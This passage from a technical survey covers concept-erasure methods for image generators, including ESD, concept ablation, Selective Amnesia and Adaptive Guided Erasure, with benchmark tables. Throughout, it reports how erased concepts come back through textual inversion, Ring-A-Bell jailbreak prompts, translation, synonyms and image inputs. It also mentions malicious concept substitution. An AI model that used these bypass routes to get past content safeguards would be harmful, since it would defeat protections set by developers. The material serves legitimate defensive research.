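### What remains of the concept

Erasing one way of referring to a thing only partly erases the others. Gandikota and colleagues removed phrases such as "Famous Tower in Paris" and then asked for the Eiffel Tower by name. The tower appeared in 38 of 100 pictures on average, down from 79 before the removal.

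Deliberate attempts to recover a concept are more successful. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, compared ESD with gradient ascent and other methods on ten objects and three art styles. One test, textual inversion, searches for an artificial input that reproduces some example images. Another lets the original model carry out the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and has the edited model finish the picture. These are the percentages of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept:

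| Test | ESD-x | ESD-u | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt for the removed concept | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Textual inversion | 65.9 | 31.8 | 0.6 |
| Finishing the original model's picture | 37.8 | 32.5 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary prompt for unrelated concepts | 71.3 | 70.4 | 52.2 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that ESD mainly redirects the prompt and leaves much of the model's knowledge in place. Textual inversion alone would be weak evidence, because the example images supply some information about the concept. The test with unfinished pictures has a similar weakness, because the original model has already begun to draw the concept in them. Gradient ascent resists both tests, but part of that resistance may come from general damage to the model, since it scores poorly on unrelated concepts.

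As erasure grew stronger, gradient ascent often converged on a single replacement for each concept, while ESD's images moved towards unconditional generation and remained varied. Someone who repeatedly prompts for the removed concept would therefore see less of a fixed pattern from ESD.

ESD has transferred poorly to newer models. On FLUX.1 Schnell, the attack success rate for nudity was 70% with ESD and 9% with the reinforcement-learning method, *FlowErase-RL*. *FlowErase-RL* attributes ESD's poor transfer to differences in architecture. The tests' guidance scale of 1 may also have contributed. At that scale, ESD's prediction in the worked example stays at −0.1 instead of becoming −2.05.

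### Anchoring negative prompts

The unconditional output can also serve as a fallback without any training. Many image generators accept a *negative prompt*, a list of things to keep out of the picture. The usual rule puts the negative prompt's prediction $\epsilon_n$ in place of the unconditional one:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_n+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_n)$$

Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) point out a flaw in this rule in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*. If a user's prompt leads to the same prediction as the negative prompt, the bracket vanishes and only $\epsilon_n$ remains, which is the prediction for the unwanted concept. With both predictions at 0.5, the sampler uses 0.5. Jain and colleagues call this *guidance collapse*, and their remedy is to change the starting point:

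$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_n)$$

The same collapse now gives 0.2, the unconditional prediction. Others had already used this formula to combine several prompts in one picture. Jain and colleagues used it as a defence and showed that attacks do cause the predictions to converge. The distance between the two predictions fell below 1.0 in 39% of cases for jailbreak prompts and 10% for harmless ones.

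They added a steering step that adjusts the noisy image whenever the two predictions are already close, bringing them closer still. This causes the collapse deliberately, so that the picture falls back to the unconditional output. They tested each part on Ring-A-Bell, a collection of prompts designed to elicit nudity from protected models, in three versions with different prompt lengths. For the image quality column, lower is better:

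| Method | Successful attacks, by prompt set | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 85–94% | 16.7 |
| Standard negative prompt | 18–35% | 18.3 |
| Unconditional anchor | 4–12% | 18.6 |
| Unconditional anchor and steering | 1–2% | 17.4 |
| ESD | 20–36% | 18.2 |

Changing the anchor removed at least about two-thirds of the remaining successes with almost no loss of image quality. It also worked on a newer model, FLUX.1-dev, where the full method reduced the number of pictures flagged as explicit from 605 to 10, while ESD left 506.

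The results for artistic styles were less clear. GPT-4o still recognised Van Gogh's style in 41% of pictures after the full method and in 100% after ESD-x, which is hard to reconcile with the low ratings in Gandikota and colleagues' study of modern artists. The automated measure looks unreliable for at least one of those artists, Kelly McKernan, whose style GPT-4o recognised more often after ESD-x (81%) than before any removal (70%).

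For objects, Jain and colleagues' method almost completely removed the chosen class, but recognition of other classes fell from 78% to 56%. Gandikota and colleagues reported a smaller loss for ESD on the same ten classes. Steering also raises the time per picture from 6.8 to 14.3 seconds. Because it doesn't change the weights, anyone who can download the model can run it without the protection.

### Models that draw one token at a time

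Some newer image generators work like language models. They divide a picture into visual tokens, each standing for a small patch, and predict them one after another. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, carried ESD's target over to these *autoregressive* models by applying it to the tokens' logits:

$$z_{\text{target}}=z_\varnothing-\eta\,(z_c-z_\varnothing)$$

If the concept's name raises a token's logit from 0.2 to 0.5, the target at $\eta=1$ is again −0.1. The target covers every token in the vocabulary, so unlike gradient ascent, it also specifies which tokens gain the probability that others lose.

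Applying ESD directly to models that draw a picture token by token failed. Such a model predicts each token from the part of the picture it has already drawn, and a picture drawn for "Coca-Cola" soon looks nothing like one drawn for an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions then reflects unrelated differences between the pictures as well as the concept. An earlier method, *EAR* (2025), compared separate pictures in this way. When Shakibania and colleagues tried EAR on a model called Liquid, image quality collapsed before the Coca-Cola branding disappeared.

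They solved this by having the frozen model draw one picture of the concept and making both predictions from the same partial picture. The difference is then largest for the tokens that depend most on the concept's name. They also trained on all positions in the picture at once and matched the whole distribution over tokens. Training on single sampled tokens removed nearly as much nudity from Liquid but raised the Fréchet Inception Distance from 15.4 to 23.2.

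The shared picture may also reduce the loss of unrelated content. Even with an empty prompt, a model that has drawn half a can tends to draw the rest, and Liquid did replace Coca-Cola cans with plainer ones. The brand was detected in 5% of its pictures, down from 95%. Gore was harder to remove. Its detection rate fell from 88% to 39% on Liquid and only from 95% to 78% on Janus-Pro.

Shakibania and colleagues then varied $\eta$ while removing nudity from three models. The table shows the percentage of pictures with detected nudity on a set of ordinary risky prompts and on Ring-A-Bell:

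| Model | $\eta$ | Risky prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Original | 45.8 | 91.6 | 14.2 |
| | 1 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 14.7 |
| | 2 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 15.4 |
| | 4 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 16.5 |
| Emu3-Gen | Original | 45.9 | 82.1 | 12.1 |
| | 1 | 5.0 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| | 2 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 25.6 |
| Janus-Pro | Original | 62.1 | 55.8 | 12.4 |
| | 1 | 33.5 | 1.1 | 12.6 |
| | 10 | 18.1 | 1.1 | 12.3 |
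| | 12 | 20.4 | 0.0 | 13.1 |

On the ordinary risky prompts, raising $\eta$ above 1 at first removed more nudity from all three models, but it badly damaged image quality on Emu3-Gen. On Liquid, raising $\eta$ from 2 to 4 made the pictures worse and left more nudity. On Janus-Pro, a value of 10 did no measurable harm, so a setting that works for one model may ruin another's pictures. EAR left nudity in 11.6% of Janus-Pro's Ring-A-Bell pictures and raised the distance to 31.6. None of these tests involved an attacker who adapts the prompts to the edited model. Erasure also weakened as the number of concepts grew. When five object classes were removed together from Janus-Pro, a detector still found them in 48% of pictures on average.

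The developer also still has to describe the concept, and the wording can matter more than $\eta$. On Emu3-Gen, a short description of nudity left an average detection rate of 28% across four sets of prompts, and a fuller one left 5%. For Coca-Cola, the shorter description worked better. The phrase "Coca-Cola logo" reduced detection on the same model to 4%, while a detailed description of white script on a red background left it at 91%.

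## Mapping the removed concept to a chosen substitute

The unconditional output gives every removed concept the same replacement. In *concept ablation*, Kumari and colleagues instead let the developer choose a substitute, or *anchor concept*, for each one. They assume the anchor is either similar to the removed concept or a broader category that includes it, such as "painting" for a painting in the style of Van Gogh.

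Suppose again that a model's predictions are single numbers, with 0.2 for an empty prompt, 0.5 for "Grumpy Cat" and 0.4 for "cat". After ablation, it predicts 0.4 for both names. Guidance with $s=7.5$ then gives $0.2+7.5\,(0.4-0.2)=1.7$ for "Grumpy Cat", the same as for "cat". An anchor therefore lets guidance steer toward a definite subject, whereas the plain unconditional target left no difference between the predictions to amplify.

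### How concept ablation works

The developer needs no pictures of the removed concept. ChatGPT writes 200 captions containing the word "cat", and the original model generates 1,000 images from them. The developer replaces "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in every caption. Each training example consists of an image $x$, its anchor prompt $c$ and the matching removed prompt $c^*$. To remove a style, the developer searches for captions that CLIP places close to the word "painting" and adds a phrase such as "in the style of Van Gogh".

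Training should bring the edited model's pictures for $c^*$ into line with the original model's pictures for $c$:

$$\min_\theta\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{0\ldots T}\mid c)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x_{0\ldots T}\mid c^*)\big)$$

Here $x_{0\ldots T}$ stands for all the stages from a finished picture to pure noise. The model generates a picture in steps, so this divergence is a sum with one term per step. Each step draws from a normal distribution with a fixed variance and a mean that depends on the predicted noise. The divergence between two such distributions is proportional to the squared distance between their means, so the aim reduces to matching two noise predictions.

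The *model-based* loss does this directly:

$$L_{\text{model}}=\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\left\lVert \text{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\big)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^*)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

The weight $w_t$ depends on the step. The stop-gradient operator, "sg", treats the anchor prediction as a constant, so training moves only the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" towards it. Strictly, the anchor prediction should come from a frozen copy of the original model. Kumari and colleagues save memory by taking it from the network being trained, assuming its predictions for "cat" hardly change.

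The *noise-based* loss is ordinary diffusion training on deliberately mislabelled pairs, such as a random cat with the caption "photo of Grumpy Cat":

$$L_{\text{noise}}=\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\left\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^*)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

For a well-trained model, the true noise $\epsilon$ equals the anchor prediction only on average and varies between examples. This may be why the noise-based version learned more slowly, taking 200 training steps compared with 100 for the model-based version. It also did worse on some concepts, such as the cartoon fish Nemo. Garg and Tiwari (2024) repeated the comparison in *Unmasking the Veil* and also found the model-based version better.

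Both losses come with a regularizer, which is the ordinary training loss on the anchor images with their own captions. One reason for it is that "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", so changing the model's response to the full phrase could also change its response to "cat" alone. The model-based loss adds a second reason, because its target is the prediction for "cat" and would move if that prediction drifted.

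Kumari and colleagues also compared training different sets of weights. When users spelled the concept's name correctly, changing only the text embedding, the numbers that represent the words of the prompt, worked as well as changing the cross-attention layers. With the text-embedding version, a small spelling mistake often brought the concept back, while the cross-attention version still kept it out. Removing one concept took about five minutes.

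### Results of concept ablation

Besides replacing Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues replaced Snoopy with a dog, Nemo with a fish and the *Star Wars* robot R2-D2 with a robot. In each case, prompts with the old name then produced an ordinary member of the category. Their baseline, gradient ascent, gradually produced noisy images and did more damage to related concepts such as BB-8, another *Star Wars* robot. Across the ablated models, the Fréchet Inception Distance on general captions rose only from 16.35 to 16.99.

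They also removed combinations of concepts. With "kids" as the anchor for "kids with guns", the model drew children without guns when given the full phrase. Extra training on separate pictures of children and of guns preserved the model's ability to draw each.

Memorized images, which are near-exact copies of training pictures, needed a different kind of anchor. Because the caption is harmless and only the copied picture must stop appearing, the researchers used paraphrases of the same caption as the anchor. Many paraphrases still produced the copy, so the researchers added the three worst to the removed prompts, kept the ten least affected as anchors and filtered any remaining copies out of the training images. They tested eight captions and counted close matches with a copy-detection model. On average, the share of copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. For a caption describing a *Captain Marvel*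 poster, it fell from 95% to 0.5%.

These figures are for the captions used in training. Garg and Tiwari removed a memorized bitcoin image, then recovered it by prompting the model with a vague sentence about the volatility of cryptocurrency investments.

The method seemed to work with different anchors. For Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues tried "British Shorthair", a single breed, and "Felidae", the family that includes lions and tigers, and both worked. This test covered one concept and two alternative anchors, so it is weak evidence about anchors in general.

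After the removal of Van Gogh's style, the model could still paint *The Starry Night* when given the title, because the training prompts had referred to the artist. Once someone notices this, the developer can remove the title too. Another remedy is to apply the loss to noisy pictures of the removed concept instead of noisy pictures of the anchor, which approximates the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. This removed famous paintings, probably because it changes the network's predictions on pictures that look like them, but it worked slightly less well for objects and characters.

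Garg and Tiwari had less success in recovering Van Gogh's style. Descriptions of his paintings, such as "Cafe terrace at night" and "Vase with 15 sunflowers", no longer produced it, and a detailed description of R2-D2 did not bring back the robot. These are only a few prompts, but they suggest that the change can extend somewhat beyond the trained wording. It did not reliably affect details within a picture. Well-known brand logos still appeared on objects until the researchers trained all the weights and used "logo" as the anchor, which may have weakened logos in general.

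### Selective Amnesia and its theorem

Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, reached a similar replacement through continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without losing old ones. They wanted to lower the likelihood of pictures of the removed concept. But diffusion models and variational autoencoders can only be trained with a lower bound on the likelihood, and lowering that bound does not necessarily lower the likelihood. When they lowered the bound for an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, the model still drew the digit 0 and drew the other digits worse.

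Their solution was to raise the likelihood of something else. The developer picks a *surrogate distribution* $q(x\mid c)$, the pictures that the removed prompt should now yield, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_f,\;x\sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_r,\;x\sim p}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big]-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

with the lower bound in place of each likelihood. The prompts to forget follow the distribution $p_f$ and those to keep follow $p_r$. The first term teaches the surrogate. The second, *generative replay*, trains the model on its own earlier pictures of other concepts, so the developer does not need the original training data. The last term penalizes changes from the original weights $\theta^*$, and the Fisher information $F_i$ makes the penalty largest for the weights to which the model's output is most sensitive.

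Theorem 1 states that learning the surrogate cannot raise the average log-likelihood of the old pictures. If $\theta^q$ is the model that fits the surrogate best, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_f,\;x\sim p}\big[\log p_{\theta^q}(x\mid c)\big]\le\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_f,\;x\sim p}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)\big]$$

By Corollary 1, the fall equals the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ between the old pictures and the surrogate, averaged over the removed prompts.

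The proof uses the fact that the average log-likelihood of data under any model equals minus the entropy of the data, minus the divergence between the data and the model. The entropy is the same for both models, so it cancels when their log-likelihoods are subtracted. The original model's divergence is zero if it has learned the data exactly, and the new model's is $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ if it has learned the surrogate exactly.

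Suppose that 90% of the original pictures for a prompt show Brad Pitt and 10% show someone else. A surrogate with the shares reversed lowers the average log-likelihood by $0.9\ln 9-0.1\ln 9$, or about 1.76. A surrogate with equal shares lowers it by only 0.37, and half of its pictures still show him. The theorem holds in both cases, so it guarantees that the likelihood falls but not that the concept is gone.

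### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee requires the original model to fit the old pictures perfectly, which no real network does. With an imperfect fit, the original model's own divergence is above zero and the inequality can fail. The theorem also describes a model trained on the surrogate alone, while the actual objective has two more terms that keep the model near its original state and could preserve some of the old pictures.

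The expectation covers only the prompts in $p_f$. For Brad Pitt, the training prompt was only his name, so the theorem doesn't cover prompts that use film titles or descriptions of him. A model could also satisfy the theorem while losing every concept it was meant to retain, which is why the method needs the penalty and the replay.

Heng and Soh measured the importance of both by removing aeroplanes from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The surrogate was uniform noise:

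| Setting | Fréchet Inception Distance for the other classes | Probability of "aeroplane" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.67 | 0.979 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 19.3 | 0.700 |
| $\lambda=10$ | 9.08 | 0.156 |
| $\lambda=100$ | 8.33 | 0.235 |
| $\lambda=10$, no replay | 126 | 0.737 |

The last column is a classifier's average probability that a picture made for the removed class shows an aeroplane. Without replay, the other classes collapsed and most of the aeroplanes remained. Most also remained with a weak penalty. At high $\lambda$, the distances were better but variety fell slightly.

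By Corollary 1, the less the surrogate resembles images of the removed concept, the further the likelihood of those images falls, so noise is a good choice by that measure. But noise is useless to the user, and anyone who sees it in response to one particular name can guess that someone has removed the concept.

### From noise to clowns

Using noise as the substitute removed the information. The classifier's probability for the digit 0 fell from 0.967 to 0.058, and its uncertainty over the ten digits rose almost to the maximum. On STL-10, another set of labelled photographs, the probability for aeroplanes fell from 0.987 to 0.019. The Fréchet Inception Distance for the remaining classes rose from 14.5 to 18.0, which Heng and Soh attribute to using only 5,000 replay images.

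For Stable Diffusion they chose realistic surrogates. They replaced Brad Pitt with 1,000 generated pictures of "a middle aged man" and Angelina Jolie with pictures of "a middle aged woman". They then produced 1,000 pictures of each celebrity from 50 new prompts and ran a face detector and a celebrity classifier on them. The comparison included ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers away from the concept during generation without changing the weights:

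| Model | No face, Pitt | Recognition score, Pitt | No face, Jolie | Recognition score, Jolie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 0.606 | 11.7% | 0.738 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 14.1% | 0.005 | 11.9% | 0.033 |
| ESD-x | 34.7% | 0.020 | 32.6% | 0.034 |
| Selective Amnesia | 5.8% | 0.075 | 4.4% | 0.077 |

The recognition score is the classifier's average probability for the celebrity when the picture contains a face. Selective Amnesia kept a person in the picture more often than the original model did, but its faces were more recognisable than ESD's. This is still true for Pitt if faceless pictures count as zero, with averages of about 0.071 for Selective Amnesia and 0.013 for ESD. Most faces scored very low and a few scored high. Heng and Soh looked at the five highest for Pitt and thought that only one might pass for him. They also suggest that Safe Latent Diffusion scored low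 because its faces were distorted.

In a second run, they replaced both celebrities with clowns, only to test how far the method could go. The model drew clowns in all kinds of settings when given either name. They also replaced Van Gogh's style with pop art, and a lion "in van gogh style" then had elements of pop art.

Nudity was harder to remove, with "a person wearing clothes" as the surrogate and "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" as the prompts to forget. On the 4,703 prompts used to test ESD, the detector's count of exposed female breasts fell from 295 to 83, compared with 26 for ESD. Many of these prompts named an artist or style associated with nudes without mentioning nudity, so training on four words did not cover them. In 1,000 pictures generated from the prompt "a photo of a naked person", the count fell from 1,389 to 245, compared with 55 for ESD. ESD did better even on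 this wording, which was close to the training prompts, although its pictures were often unrelated to the request.

The replacement sometimes spread beyond the trained name. A prompt about the film *Maleficent*, in which Jolie plays the title role, produced the substitute although it did not mention her. Jennifer Aniston's face also changed slightly, while Oprah Winfrey and Jackie Chan looked much the same. Training only the cross-attention layers left Aniston's face intact but made the model less likely to apply the substitution to indirect prompts, so reducing collateral damage increased leakage.

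### An independent comparison

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, tested both methods on 33 concepts with about 10,000 prompts each. Both used "middle aged man" or "middle aged woman" for celebrities and "animated character" for cartoon and game characters. The table shows the percentage of pictures that still contained the removed concept:

| Category | Original | Concept ablation | Selective Amnesia | ESD |
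|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 62.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 8.5 |
| Artists' styles | 63.8 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| Characters | 68.3 | 33.0 | 16.3 | 4.7 |
| Nudity, violence and disturbing content | 64.7 | 43.8 | 32.7 | 34.3 |

Mapping to a substitute worked well for celebrities but much less well for styles and characters. Part of the difference may come from training, because for celebrities Moon and colleagues ran concept ablation for more steps and at a higher learning rate than in its original settings.

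Selective Amnesia's stronger removal had severe side effects. After it removed a celebrity, the Fréchet Inception Distance averaged 23.7, compared with 13.9 for concept ablation and 13.2 for the original model. Moon and colleagues also prompted the models for 100 things closely related to each removed celebrity. The original model drew them correctly 48% of the time, concept ablation 43%, ESD 20% and Selective Amnesia 10%. Selective Amnesia and concept ablation used the same substitutes but had very different side effects, so the substitute alone does not determine the collateral damage.

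Their results for Brad Pitt reverse Heng and Soh's ranking. He appeared in 7.7% of ESD's pictures and in almost none of Selective Amnesia's. The two studies used different prompts and versions of Stable Diffusion, and one averaged probabilities while the other counted pictures. The general damage to Selective Amnesia's pictures may also have made the faces harder to recognise.

Concept ablation was the best of the seven methods at preserving the rest of a request. For a prompt asking for Ariana Grande in front of a skyline with a hot air balloon, the researchers checked whether the skyline and balloon appeared. Across the celebrity prompts, 59% of such details appeared with concept ablation, compared with 54% for ESD and 48% for Selective Amnesia. An anchor makes this easier because the training captions change only the name. Concept ablation also took at most an hour on one graphics processor,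 compared with more than 476 hours for Selective Amnesia, although Heng and Soh reported about 20 hours on four processors for their own runs of Selective Amnesia.

### A mapping tied to the words

Translating the prompts into five other European languages raised concept ablation's celebrity rate from 2.2% to 12.8%. The training had changed the model's response to English captions, but some of the old association survived in the other languages.

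Later methods tie the substitution more closely to the text. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) describes *Unified Concept Editing* (UCE) and *Mass Concept Erasure* (MACE) as moving the mapping from the noise predictions into the cross-attention layers. UCE needs only seconds to solve an equation for new weights that process the removed name the way the old weights processed the substitute.

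Such an edit does little when the concept is supplied as an image. Das, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?*, had edited models reconstruct images of removed concepts with an empty prompt. The models reproduced Grumpy Cat, R2-D2 and six celebrities about as well as the unedited model did, and a celebrity classifier still recognised the people over 80% of the time. This is weak evidence that the weights retain the concept, since the input image already shows it. But it shows that a substitution learned for a name gives no protection in an image-editing service, where users supply their own pictures.

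### Who chooses the substitute

Heng and Soh list the need to pick a surrogate by hand as a limitation. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which applies anchors to flow-matching models, a newer family of image models, replaces the manual choice with a rule. The anchor is the removed concept's immediate parent category, or a clearly different concept of the same kind if no parent is obvious. A language model can apply the rule, provided that the image model can draw the suggested anchor and the anchor does not imply the removed concept.

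The training objectives don't require such a rule. Kumari and colleagues warn that someone could make a model produce Garfield for "Grumpy Cat", and Heng and Soh warn that someone could alter concepts maliciously, for instance to erase historical events. The clown experiment shows that such a change would require only a different set of 1,000 images, with the same training procedure.

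## How close the substitute should be

A developer who removes "English springer", a breed of spaniel, could make the prompt produce another spaniel, a dog of no particular breed, a garbage truck or whatever the model draws for an empty prompt. Kumari and colleagues tried only two alternative substitutes for a single concept. Bui and colleagues ran a larger comparison, keeping the erasure method fixed and changing only the substitute.

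### The NetFive experiment

Their test set, NetFive, contains 25 concepts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so an existing ImageNet classifier could check whether a picture showed the right thing. The concepts form five groups, each with a main concept and four relatives:

| Main concept | Relatives |
|---|---|
| English springer | Clumber spaniel (315), English setter (160), Blenheim spaniel (45), Border collie (39) |
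| Garbage truck | Moving van (244), fire engine (188), ambulance (97), school bus (33) |
| French horn | Bassoon (327), trombone (210), oboe (199), saxophone (38) |
| Church | Monastery (445), bell cote (274), dome (134), library (17) |
| Cassette player | Polaroid camera (78), loudspeaker (51), typewriter keyboard (19), projector (9) |

The researchers found the relatives by generating 500 pictures of each main concept and running the classifier on them. Each number is the count of those pictures for which the classifier's ten best guesses included the relative, so "close" here means easy to confuse by sight.

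To measure damage, they generated 500 pictures of each concept with each edited model. The *detection score* $G(c)$ is the share of pictures in which the classifier lists concept $c$ among its five best guesses. Counting only the best guess would be too strict, because the classifier often mistakes one dog breed for another. The damage that erasing $c_e$ does to another concept $c_j$ is the fall in the score:

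$$\Delta(c_e,c_j)=G_{\text{original}}(c_j)-G_{\text{edited}}(c_j)$$

The researchers first used the empty prompt as the target. Erasing the English springer reduced its score to zero and sharply lowered the scores of the other dogs, but hardly changed those of most vehicles, instruments, buildings and devices. Removing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity also did little harm to most of the 25 concepts. However, the scores for the oboe and the bell cote (a small rooftop structure that holds a bell) fell whatever the researchers erased. The original model already drew these two poorly, with scores of roughly 60–80%.

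Erasing one concept could hurt a second more than erasing the second hurt the first. Strong damage was limited to nearby concepts, but measures based on the classifier's confidence also detected weak damage to more distant ones.

Bui and colleagues then erased each group's main concept with seven different targets:

| Target | Removal of the old concept | Damage to other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym | Weakest | Least |
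| Two related concepts | Effective | Low, and the best balance in all five groups |
| The broader category, such as "dog" | Slightly weaker than with most targets | Relatives still suffer |
| Two unrelated concepts | Effective | About the same as for the empty prompt |
| The empty prompt | Effective | Strong among relatives |

Good targets included the Clumber spaniel for the English springer, and either a moving van or a school bus for the garbage truck. The school bus is the most distantly related option in its group, so a good target does not have to be the closest one.

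Concept ablation often uses broader categories as anchors, and the result for these categories counts against that choice. Mapping the French horn to "musical instrument horn" still harmed other instruments. Removal was also slightly weaker, with detection of the old concept apparently falling by 83 points when "truck" replaced the garbage truck and by 78 points when "audio device" replaced the cassette player. One likely reason for the weaker removal is that a model asked for a truck sometimes draws a garbage truck.

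The patterns also appeared in Stable Diffusion 2.1, although there the projector took the oboe's place as one of the two fragile concepts.

### Why a distant target harms the neighbours

Bui and colleagues suggest that turning a springer into another dog takes a smaller change to the weights than turning it into a generic photograph. A simplified linear model shows how this could produce their results. Suppose that the network's prediction for a concept with features $x$ is $w\cdot x$. The smallest change to the weights $w$ that shifts the prediction for the erased concept $x_e$ by $\delta$ also shifts the prediction for any other concept $x_j$ by

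$$\delta\,\frac{x_e\cdot x_j}{\lVert x_e\rVert^2}$$

The fraction measures how much the two concepts overlap. Suppose that it is 0.8 for another spaniel and 0.05 for a garbage truck, and that the original prediction for the springer is 0.5:

| Target | Target's prediction | Shift for the springer | Shift for the other spaniel | Shift for the garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
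| Sibling breed | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.004 |
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.015 |

Damage is local because distant concepts overlap little with the erased one. It grows with the distance between the erased concept and the target. It can be asymmetric because both $\delta$ and $\lVert x_e\rVert$ depend on which concept the developer erases. Using the synonym as the target does almost no harm, but it also barely changes the springer. This model is linear, unlike a real network, and it does not explain why poorly drawn concepts are so fragile.

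### Adaptive Guided Erasure

Choosing a relative by hand is slow when there are many concepts to erase. Bui and colleagues' method, *Adaptive Guided Erasure* (AGE), searches for the target $a$ during training:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{c_e}\;\max_{a}\Big[\underbrace{\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c_e)-\epsilon_0(a)\rVert^2}_{L_1}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\lVert\epsilon_\theta(a)-\epsilon_0(a)\rVert^2}_{L_2}\Big]$$

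Here $\epsilon_0$ is the frozen original network and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the edited one. Training adjusts the weights to lower both terms. Lowering $L_1$ makes the erased prompt behave like the target, and lowering $L_2$ keeps the target's own pictures as they were.

The search for the target instead raises both terms. Raising $L_1$ favours a target unlike what the erased prompt currently yields, which should exclude synonyms. Raising $L_2$ favours the concept that training has disturbed most, which should be closely related to the erased concept because strong damage is local. On its own, $L_1$ would favour the most distant concept available, but the target stays close because of $L_2$ and because the search considers only the 100 vocabulary entries whose text embeddings are most similar to the erased concept's.

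Testing all 100 at every step would take too long, so AGE learns a score $\pi_i$ for each candidate and blends their embeddings. The weights in the blend come from the *Gumbel-Softmax* function, usually written as

$$w_i=\frac{e^{(\pi_i+g_i)/\gamma}}{\sum_j e^{(\pi_j+g_j)/\gamma}}$$

where $g_i$ is random noise and $\gamma$ is a temperature. Ignoring the noise, two candidates with scores of 1.0 and 0.8 would have weights of 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 1. At AGE's setting of 0.1, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. A few candidates therefore dominate the target, but gradient-based training can still adjust the blend. Each training step updates the scores once and then the network once.

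Blending two concepts gradually can still change the pictures abruptly. When the researchers gradually mixed "Border collie" into "English springer", the pictures jumped from one breed to the other, whereas mixing in "church" changed them little by little.

For the main test, Bui and colleagues used ten easily recognised object classes. In each of four runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they erased five classes together and tried to keep the other five. The table again uses the classifier's five best guesses. AP is an earlier method by several of the same researchers:

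| Method | Erased classes no longer recognised (%) | Kept classes still recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4 | 97.6 |
| ESD | 88.9 | 56.1 |
| UCE | 100 | 49.5 |
| Concept ablation | 96.8 | 66.5 |
| MACE | 97.6 | 72.8 |
| AP | 96.1 | 79.9 |
| AGE | 95.7 | 95.6 |

AGE kept nearly everything while erasing about as much as most of the other methods. Its advantage was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it preserved 83% of the kept classes and ESD preserved 75%.

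For nudity, the search passed through targets such as "model", "drawing" and "toy". On the 4,703 prompts that Gandikota and colleagues used, a detector found exposed body parts in 1.5% of AGE's pictures, 1.7% of AP's and 2.4% of ESD's. With a more sensitive detector setting, AP's rate was lower than AGE's, at 3.6% compared with 5.1%. AGE had the best Fréchet Inception Distance, 14.2 compared with 15.5 for AP.

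Results for five artists' styles were mixed. AGE's pictures had a CLIP score of 22.4 for the erased artist and 30.5 for the others. AP erased slightly more (21.6) and preserved slightly less (30.1). MACE preserved the most (31.5) but left much of the erased style in place (28.0).

### How the vocabulary moves the balance

AGE's results depend heavily on the vocabulary it searches. The researchers usually took the candidates for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 labels, but they also tried a list of 100 objects that ChatGPT gave as similar to the erased one. For "church", AGE then chose targets such as "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". With the ChatGPT lists, the classifier still recognised the erased classes in 58% of pictures, compared with 6.5% with the ImageNet vocabulary. Recognition of the kept classes was only slightly better, at 96% instead of 94%. Raising $L_1$ evidently cannot exclude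 near-synonyms when the list contains little else. The ImageNet vocabulary may have an unfair advantage, because the test classifier uses the same labels.

The same dependence appeared when Bui and colleagues erased all 25 NetFive concepts together and checked 75 others:

| Method | Erased concepts still recognised (%) | Other concepts still recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 22 | 72 |
| AGE, ImageNet labels | 34 | 92 |
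| AGE, 3,000 common English words | 20 | 74 |
| UCE | 0 | 0.1 |

With common words, AGE did about as well as ESD on both measures. With ImageNet labels, the same algorithm did much less damage but left far more of the erased concepts.

AGE was also more likely to produce the erased class when the prompt used a synonym. After the removal of five object classes, prompts such as "trash truck" for "garbage truck" produced a recognisable picture of the erased class 38% of the time with AGE, 18% with ESD and 15% with MACE. A nearby target changes the model less, which may leave other names for the concept less affected.

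### Choosing a sibling before training

SELECT, a method by Zhang and colleagues, picks the target before training begins, so developers can combine it with existing erasure methods. The researchers based it on a test of ten concepts, including Pikachu, the Eiffel Tower and knives. They compared five types of target: concepts that overlap with the removed one, concepts that only look like it, generic or empty prompts, unrelated concepts, and *sibling exclusive concepts*, which belong to the same parent category as the removed concept but lack its defining features.

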